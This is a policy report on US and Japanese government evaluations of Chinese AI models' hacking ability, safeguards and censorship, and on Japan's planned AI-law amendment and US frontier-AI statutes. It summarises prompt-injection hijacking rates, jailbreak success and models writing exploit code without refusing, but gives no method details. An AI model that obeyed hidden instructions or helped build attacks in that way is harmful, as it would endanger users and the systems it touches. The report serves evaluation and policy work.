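The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Private testers disagree about the size of the gap. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Anthropic got working attacks from GLM-5.3 in 12% of attempts and from its own Mythos in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has little reason to exaggerate how close the two models are.

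CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model, and before its weights were due to be released. The hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model scores more points the further its attack code gets, from crashing the program to running whatever the attacker wants. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never reached the last stage, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

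In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, though the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A human expert would need about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the 2026 evaluations. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The scores below are percentages from that assessment.

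| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
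| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on exam questions but do much worse on long practical tasks. When GLM-5.2 worked as an agent, none of 31 publicly known attacks that hide instructions in e-mails or documents hijacked it. When CAISI's software devised attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other Chinese models did, but not as long as the American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but did not refuse to develop attack code in any of ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

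CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of two months. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model at that level, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven.

### The 2025 results

The evaluations of 2025 were broader and more political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers 19 benchmarks and reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. An American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When a common jailbreak was used, R1-0528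 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Three months later, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark, against 66.7% for Opus 4, but narrowly beat every American model in the comparison on one set of mathematics problems. Its censorship depended heavily on language. Its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

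These figures are not a reliable guide to current Chinese models. The cost result had reversed by May 2026, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. The censorship results may still hold, but CAISI's published 2026 evaluations of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 did not repeat that test.

### How sound the comparisons are

CAISI estimates the lag with a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

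A single ability score does not show the uneven results in the table above, so the size of the lag depends on which tests are included. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight and chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which addresses the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests. CAISI also used the developers' recommended settings and first reproduced some of the scores the developers had reported.

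Other estimates are close to CAISI's. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that export controls and American defences against copying may widen the gap to nine months. Together, these estimates are solid evidence that Chinese models trail by some months, but the exact number is unreliable.

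A weaker point is that CAISI and the British institute did not name the American models they compared with K3, so readers cannot check the averages. In the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek's V4 or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This made the comparison as hard as possible for V4, so its win is more convincing than a win over an expensive flagship would have been.

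CAISI compared the capability of GLM-5.2 and K3 with that of American models whose outer safeguards were switched off. When it tested the security of GLM-5.2, it switched the American safeguards back on and added none to the Chinese model. Each choice is defensible, since the capability tests aimed to find the limits of ability and the security test aimed to copy ordinary use. But both choices favour the American models, and a company running GLM-5.2 could add its own filters.

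CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 on its own rented servers from downloaded weights. It had tested the 2025 DeepSeek models the same way (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This method suits a firm that downloads a model, but CAISI warns that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security. The evaluations therefore provide no evidence about what happens to data that people type into DeepSeek's app, which was the subject of Japan's first notice.

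Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion than CAISI's tests supported. He described the 2025 evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results were a good reason not to build an e-mail agent on R1, but a lower mathematics score does not make a model dangerous, and "foreign AI" would include Japanese models. NIST's main findings did not include a hidden backdoor, which would have been the best evidence for a warning based on country of origin.

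The House Homeland Security Committee has the best answer to that criticism, which is that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations cannot detect. This is a fair reason for caution in a defence ministry but a poor one for a general ban, because no test could refute it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, observes that people in Washington kept talking of China "catching up" even as evaluations kept showing a Chinese lag. In her view, policy follows perceived threats more than benchmark scores. If she is right, better measurements from CAISI will change American policy less than one might hope.

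### What Japan does

Japan's procurement rules do not name Chinese companies. Under an agreement among ministries that took effect in April 2019, officials buying sensitive IT systems ask the government's cybersecurity centre about supply-chain risks. The agreement mentions no country, but it was widely understood as a way to keep out Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The Digital Agency's May 2025 guideline on buying and using generative AI tells each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and gives buyers a checklist of risks. A ministry can therefore turn down a Chinese model without any public finding against it, but suppliers cannot easily tell in advance which products will be accepted. In Washington, the House chairmen cite Huawei as a reason to act openly and early, because removing its equipment later cost billions of dollars.

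Japanese companies have built products on Chinese weights. CyberAgent, an internet company, released a Japanese-language model based on a smaller version of R1 within days of R1's launch. ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecoms company KDDI, built reasoning models on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. So did the AI company ABEJA, with funding from a METI programme for domestic AI development. This funding is consistent with the government's public warning about DeepSeek's app, because a company that runs a model on its own servers sends no data to China.

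The remaining risks are in the weights themselves, which may have weak safeguards, slanted answers or poisoned training data. CAISI's tests address the first two, so its evaluations are more useful to ABEJA than the Japanese privacy notice. But CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, not Japanese. The results varied so much by language that a Japanese developer cannot use them to predict what a model would do in Japanese. J-AISI would be the obvious body to find out, but in early 2026 nobody there was examining models for attempts to steer opinion.

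J-AISI tests Chinese models for hacking ability. It called GLM-5.2's attack-code ability limited, but four weeks later, on 30 October 2026, it reported that GLM-5.3's was more than twice as high, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16, lower than its predecessor. J-AISI's staff read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its code to the scoring tool. They changed three settings that control how the model receives its earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. If J-AISI had published the first score, Japanese companies could have concluded that the newer model posed little risk.

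J-AISI's 16-point scale is the one ExploitBench uses, so its results can be compared with CAISI's after all, at least roughly.

| Model | J-AISI, share of points | CAISI, share of points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | About 61%, best of three attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% (17.5% before the change of settings) | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 38% |

The agreement on GLM-5.2 is encouraging, and both institutes rank the three models in the same order. J-AISI gave each model one attempt per task, which probably explains much of the gap on GLM-5.3. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with the outer safeguards switched off, and J-AISI is not known to have had that option. These two separate papers are the closest thing yet to a common Japanese and American test of a model.

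J-AISI cited CAISI's score for GLM-5.3, the clearest known case of a Japanese agency using CAISI's work on Chinese models. There is no public sign that Japanese ministries use that work when they buy AI. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations for federal purchasing, so its findings can reach American buyers more directly.

### Market share, data and cyber defence

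The American evaluations serve a competition for customers. In 2025 CAISI tested models and also counted downloads, finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The House Homeland Security Committee more bluntly recommends that the United States "build the American alternative" because it has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. China's government is competing for the same users. President Xi Jinping promoted open models and AI as an "international public good" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026).

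However, market share explains the 2025 evaluation better than those of 2026. An institute whose only aim was to promote American models would not have published that V4 was cheaper than its American rival, or that GLM-5.2 had withstood every public hijacking attack. The recent evaluations concentrate on hacking and biology. The United States is also concerned about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way, according to The Korea Times. CAISI's capability scores cannot settle that accusation, because a model could get the same score with or without distillation.

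Japan's approach to Chinese models was a matter of data protection and procurement in 2025 but has since expanded to cybersecurity. J-AISI intended its October tests of GLM-5.3 to help defenders decide which software flaws to repair first, since attackers can run the model on their own machines. It proposed a procedure, AI-MEVIS, in which a company checks whether it uses the affected product, whether outsiders can reach that product and whether the repair is installed. J-AISI acknowledged that it had not tested whether the procedure improves those decisions. It also cautioned that the test ran V8 on its own, without the browser's other protections, and used known flaws that may have appeared in the model's training data.

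Japan has less reason than the United States to want Chinese models to fail. It has few frontier developers to protect, its companies save money by building on Qwen, and its government wants to avoid depending too much on any one country, including the United States. A Japanese evaluation that found a Chinese model safe enough for some purpose would not upset anyone at METI, whereas CAISI would have to publish the same finding under a commerce secretary who calls foreign AI dangerous. This gives J-AISI an opportunity to repeat CAISI's hijacking and censorship tests in Japanese on the same downloaded weights, without needing permission from a developer or Washington.

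## What Japan's AI law asks of developers, now and under the planned revision

Japan's AI Promotion Act gives J-AISI no power to require testing, so the institute still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The act directs companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for refusing. In November 2026 the government drafted an amendment that would let officials demand information from providers of the most capable AI services, including foreign companies, and punish those that refuse.

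### The law as enacted

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, Japan had been slow to develop and use AI, and many people were anxious about the risks. The government wanted to promote the technology and address its risks together, but put more weight on promotion. In the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), officials gave the law's purposes as improving people's lives and growing the economy, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

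Most of the Act concerns the government's own work. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to. The government must draw up a basic plan, support research, share facilities, train people, help write international rules, and issue guidelines that match those rules.

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and a second in July 2026. The plan sets tasks for ministries, so developers cannot breach it, but it can affect them through subsidies and public purchasing. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) lists the July priorities as AI for particular industries, AI that controls machines, more specialists, and better data from workplaces. The government revised the plan quickly, and the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to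 comment on the draft. It had made the same complaint about the guidelines on responsible AI development and use, and asked for about a month.

Two articles matter most to companies. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with the measures of national and local government. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI development and use, and analyses cases in which using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way has infringed people's rights. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures", according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Neither article carries a penalty.

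Suppose the hospital's letter-writing tool put one patient's diagnosis in another patient's letter. Under Article 16, officials could gather information, work out what had gone wrong, and advise the software firm and its competitors, but they could not make the firm answer questions or withdraw the tool. The privacy regulator might be able to do more, because the leak would also involve the law on personal information.

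The Act was meant to work alongside laws that already had penalties. For example, fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and the financial regulator still supervises banks that use chatbots. But laws for particular industries mostly apply where a product reaches its users. As a participant pointed out at the first meeting of the group reviewing the Act, these laws leave the development and testing of the underlying model largely unregulated.

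### Why the law had no penalties

The government considered binding rules before it wrote the Act. In February 2024 four lawyers and a professor prepared *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a paper for a ruling-party working group. They noted that Europe, the United States and China were moving to regulate frontier models, and asked whether Japan needed to do the same. Three of the five now sit on the group reviewing the Act.

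The AI Strategy Council set up a study group that summer. It met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to a summary by the two bodies. They recommended a mixture of existing laws and guidelines based on the Hiroshima Process, with government investigations and advice. They published the full report, *中間とりまとめ*, in February 2025.

The reasoning was clear by December 2024, when the council approved an interim version. The experts advising Japan's Cabinet Office thought that too much regulation could hold back innovation, and that lawmakers should legislate only where they could not expect companies to act voluntarily. But they wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information after a serious problem. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials to submit a bill quickly. The Act gives the government a legal basis to ask for this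 information, but companies can decline.

Japan's government still has a strong economic reason to keep the rules narrow, because it expects large gains from AI. In its July 2026 slides, the Cabinet Office noted that real wages had risen about 3% in Japan over 30 years, compared with about 50% in the United States. It also cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working time, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

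A supplementary clause in the Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of events in Japan and abroad, and to act if necessary. The study group had advised the government to keep examining the rules as risks developed.

### Why the review came so soon

The government started a formal review of the Act in October 2026, less than 14 months after it came fully into force. The best-documented reason is hacking. Jiji Press reported in June that the draft of the second basic plan emphasised the growing risk of AI-aided cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The officials who set up the review also said that a highly capable model might behave unexpectedly and endanger lives.

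The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had been pressing for more testing since December 2025. The party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) called for J-AISI to rely on other public institutes and private bodies for model evaluations at first, build up its own capability later, and strengthen its cybersecurity testing. One heading in the party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published in May, describes a move from the strength of regulation to "the design of trust".

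The government had also tried Article 16 and run into its limits. In an outline of the planned changes published on 18 November, Japan's Cabinet Office disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with an investigation under the article. It did not name the companies or the subject of the investigation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies withheld something important or ignored a routine questionnaire. But in 2024, the experts had wanted legislation where voluntary cooperation could not be expected, and the government could now point to cases where companies had not cooperated.

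At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, members said that the voluntary system worked in some places and not in others. Some thought it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Members also asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm was only likely, since Article 16 deals with infringements that have already happened. If a tool could help attackers break into a hospital's computers, for example, a report demanded after an infringement would come too late.

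Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister in the Cabinet Office, told the meeting that officials could no longer treat the question as simply whether to tighten or loosen regulation. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the French-hosted conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member working group. The other members are two more academics, two lawyers, a representative of the business federation Keidanren, and the chief executive of ABEJA, which built models on Alibaba's Qwen. The government had a draft thirty days after the group's first meeting, while the study group behind the original Act took about seven months to finish its report.

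### How the amendment would work

Officials presented an initial proposal on 11 November, the outline on 18 November and a fuller draft to the government's AI strategy panel on 27 November. The main steps are similar in all three:

1. *Choose the risks.* The new duties would cover cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.
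2. *Choose the providers by capability.* The duties would apply to companies that provide AI services capable of playing a central part in such harm. Officials would consider leaving out services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.
3. *Check for use in Japan.* A service would have to be in use in Japan to some extent. If it is, the Cabinet Office wants the law to apply to a foreign provider as a matter of course.
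4. *Require safety measures.* According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relied on other outlets' reports of the latest draft, providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with the listed weapons. The government would put the technical details in guidelines, which it can change as models improve.
5. *Require reports.* Providers would have to report serious harm, and the government could also ask them for information.
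6. *Recommend, then order.* If safeguards were inadequate, the government would first recommend improvements. If a provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason, it would receive an order.
7. *Penalise refusal.* Penalties would apply to a provider that disobeyed an order or did not answer a request for information.

If an American company offered such a model in Japan and criminals used it to break into the hospital in Osaka, the company would already have had to take measures to prevent the model from giving this kind of help. It would report the attack, and officials could ask which safeguards were in place and how the criminals got around them. If the officials thought the safeguards were too weak, they would recommend changes. A company that answered the questions and made the changes would pay no penalty under the AI law, however poor its safeguards had been during the attack.

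The Cabinet Office wrote in the outline that regulating AI development and use as such would not be appropriate. It rejected direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do in AI research and use, and instead wants what it calls indirect penalties, which protect the government's ability to get information and have its orders obeyed. In *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV quotes Shiozaki as saying that the rules were meant to let the government collect full information about AI when necessary or in an emergency.

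Companies that build another firm's model into their own products would probably avoid most of these duties. The Cabinet Office thinks the model's developer should take the safety measures, and is wary of imposing the same duties on firms that use a model the law already covers. The maker of the letter-writing tool would therefore depend on its supplier to comply. This fits the role-based approach of the AI Guidelines for Business and protects most Japanese AI companies, which more often build on other companies' models than compete with them.

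### What officials have not settled

The outline did not include a capability threshold, penalty amounts or a date for a bill. According to Infobae, the draft of 27 November still had no minimum number of users or amount for fines, but it included training computation as a possible measure of capability. The table separates what officials have written, what they have left open and what only the press has reported.

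| Point | Official drafts, November 2026 | Open, or only in press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Able to play a central part in serious harm | The threshold and how to measure it |
| Use in Japan | In use to some extent | The number of users |
| Companies covered | Foreign and Japanese; none named | Press lists of likely targets |
| Safety measures | A legal duty | The details, including checks on users' identity |
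| Incident reports | A legal duty | The deadline |
| Inspections of premises | To be considered; any power would be limited and protect trade secrets | Inspections of firms with weak safeguards |
| Fines | Set with other Japanese digital laws as a guide | Up to ¥100 million |
| Prison | Not among the reported provisions | Up to one year |
| J-AISI | A larger role, written into the law | How large, and with what powers |

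The fine of ¥100 million, about $627,000, was reported by the newspaper Nikkei, and the government has not proposed it. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, also reported prison terms, but other accounts of the draft do not mention them, so that claim is unconfirmed. Even if Nikkei is right, the fine would hardly matter to a company the size of Google. A company that defied an order would have more to fear from losing government customers.

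Jiji Press thought the officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Infobae cited a South Korean newspaper, the Seoul Economic Daily, which added Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The newspaper also reported the identity checks for people who use models with strong hacking abilities. If the government adopts such checks, they could affect ordinary customers more than anything else in the amendment.

The officials mentioned two deadlines for incident reports, the 15 days that California generally allows and the 72 hours planned in New York and Illinois. Fifteen days is far too long to warn other hospitals of an attack in progress, but it gives a company enough time to explain what happened. The officials could set a short deadline for a first notice and a longer one for the full report.

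It is also unclear whether a company would face a penalty for failing to report an incident that the government had not yet heard of. The Cabinet Office's list of provisions in the outline includes penalties for breaching the reporting duty, but Infobae mentions penalties only for refusing to answer a government request. If Infobae is correct, a company could stay silent without penalty until the government asked. This matters more than the size of the fine, because the government is amending the law mainly to get information it does not have.

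The reporting duty apparently grew during November. The outline required companies to report serious harm that had already occurred, while the later draft reportedly also covered a concrete risk of such harm. Under that draft, a developer that discovered criminals using its model to prepare an attack would have to report it before the attack took place.

### What the companies told the working group

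On 11 November the working group heard from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer. The Cabinet Office had asked each company how it saw the risks, what it was doing about them, and what rules it thought necessary. It published four of the six submissions but withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI, which was one of the two companies that Jiji named.

Anthropic wanted more legal requirements than the other two companies whose positions are known. It asked for a Hiroshima Process report to count towards Japanese duties, and for developers of the most advanced models to be legally required to report serious incidents and file risk reports every six months. Anthropic already publishes much of this material, so binding rules would burden it less than a competitor that does not.

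Google warned against a "rigid approach" to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company offers a model. It wanted incident reports to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights.

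SB Intuitions accepted that companies might have to report, but only as much as the purpose required and without an excessive burden in handing over trade secrets. It was more concerned about foreign competitors, arguing that if the rules did not apply to services run from abroad, Japanese companies that took precautions would bear the burden alone.

The Cabinet Office adopted much of this a week later. It promised consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets, no duplicate procedures and coverage of foreign services. SB Intuitions' main request became part of the scope. Anthropic obtained rules limited to advanced models, but none of the five provisions in the outline requires regular risk reports. Google did less well on incidents, if the later draft covers risks as well as actual damage. The duty to take safety measures could also affect a model before launch, because a provider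 can hardly add every safeguard afterwards. However, none of the published provisions requires official approval.

### Is a light law still enough?

Several members of the working group wanted to keep the law narrow. They argued that existing laws already deal with many AI risks, including those to personal information, and that lawmakers should not use an AI law for everything. The Cabinet Office agreed, so the draft covers only a few risks. Members also warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. The officials promised clear criteria but have not written them yet.

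The clearest criteria for deciding which models the law covers may not be the most accurate. Training computation gives a company a number to check in advance, and both the EU and some American states use one. But one opinion at the first meeting was that the computation needed would fall over time and that the government would also have to measure capability. A computation threshold alone could miss a small but dangerous model. With a capability threshold, a company might not know it was covered until someone had tested its model, and the result can depend heavily on the tester's settings, as J-AISI found with GLM-5.3. A workable law would probably need a computation threshold to decide which companies must test their models and a capability test to decide which must then take further measures.

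The concern about competitiveness is weaker than in 2024 because the draft would apply to few Japanese companies. The more realistic risk is that an American developer might launch its best models later in Japan, or leave out some features, to avoid the new duties. Japan's banks have already had to wait for Mythos. This risk grows with the burden of the rules, so it is more an argument for accepting foreign reports and tests where possible, as Anthropic proposed, than for having no rules.

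The planned revision has also been criticized as too weak. Members of the working group raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The Cabinet Office rejected the direct penalties, and the outline contains no separate emergency power. If a model were already helping attackers, making a recommendation before issuing an order might take too long, unless the government could issue the order at once.

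The largest gap concerns open-weight models. The amendment would regulate companies that provide an AI service, but someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it at home isn't using a service. Members raised the case of a model whose developer nobody can identify, and the government has not published an answer. If a Japanese company hosted the model for customers, it might become the provider, since no company upstream would have taken the legally required measures. The law could do nothing about attackers who ran the model on their own machines. J-AISI's work on which software flaws to repair first would help more against them than any duty on providers.

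Enforcement abroad is also uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese subsidiaries, which officials can summon, question and fine. A developer with many Japanese users but no office there could ignore an order, and the government has not explained how it would respond. Such defiance would leave SB Intuitions' complaint unanswered in the cases where it matters most.

### What the change would mean for J-AISI

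J-AISI might gain the most from the amendment. The outline gives it a larger role that was not in the first proposal, and according to Infobae it could carry out technical investigations for the government. A developer that has kept an unreleased model from J-AISI could have to answer its questions, at least when something has gone wrong. The Cabinet Office has not proposed a general right to test models before release.

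The new role would also strain the institute. Investigations need staff who can check a frontier developer's claims, and J-AISI has few of them. Its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI depend on voluntary exchanges, and the companies may become more careful about what they tell a body that could later investigate them. The government could reduce this problem by assigning investigations and discussions of test methods to separate staff, but that would be hard in such a small organisation.

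The government plans to consult the public and submit a bill to parliament's 2027 ordinary session. Shiozaki and his colleagues must also agree on the text with the ruling coalition parties. After the consultation on the basic plan, business groups will be watching how long this one lasts.

On 24 November a separate government panel, also under Shishido, began to discuss who should be liable for damage caused by AI agents, for example when one makes a purchase that its user did not want. The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*. Parliament may therefore have to vote on the new duties before the government has decided whether a user, a provider or a developer should compensate the victim.

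## One frontier model under both countries' rules

Suppose an American company with annual revenue above $500 million releases a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Many people in Japan use it. Three months later, attackers use it against a group of hospitals in Osaka. This scenario is invented, but the American laws and the Japanese draft of November 2026 are real.

The company's binding duties in the United States would come from three states, because Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models.

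### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three laws apply to "frontier developers", which train foundation models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning by the same developer, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The invented model's training compute is three times that threshold and 30 times the EU's. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, such as the invented company, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

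| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
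| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Warning if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year, with a fee |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

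The central document is the safety framework, in which the company explains how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and how it responds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the company's own danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using the model internally. The state doesn't set the thresholds, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks the rules in its published framework. A company therefore takes less legal risk by promising less, although customers and critics can compare its framework with those of other companies.

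The transparency report comes out with each new model and lists basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. A system card, which many developers already publish with a model, is enough if it contains these items. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

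New York copied most of this. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's approach. It also notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting duties by regulation, including on what a company must provide after an incident.

Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company followed the law's requirements, including the company's own framework, but does not have to test the model. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other,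 and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, although the company may require it to read them on the premises and forbid copying. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, and only the attorneys general can sue for it. The laws will probably work more through publicity and the risk of making a false statement than through fines.

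### The accord and the plans in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and adds no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Signatories commit to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for unintended access to other systems.
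2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

The companies will meet regularly to agree on best practice, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor or test method. Two signatories could both pass an audit while meeting different standards. Audit findings go to each company's board, and none of the four layers sends them to a government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order on testing models before release. The president also set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days from early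 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. By early December it had met the six signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord may have more force through state law than on its own. California bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the invented company signed the accord and told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls when it had hired no auditor, it could face a penalty in California. The same reasoning should apply to a false claim in a Hiroshima Process report, which the OECD does not verify. No court is known to have tested either argument.

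According to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), members of Congress introduced two AI bills in July 2026. The bipartisan Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, also addresses catastrophic risks.

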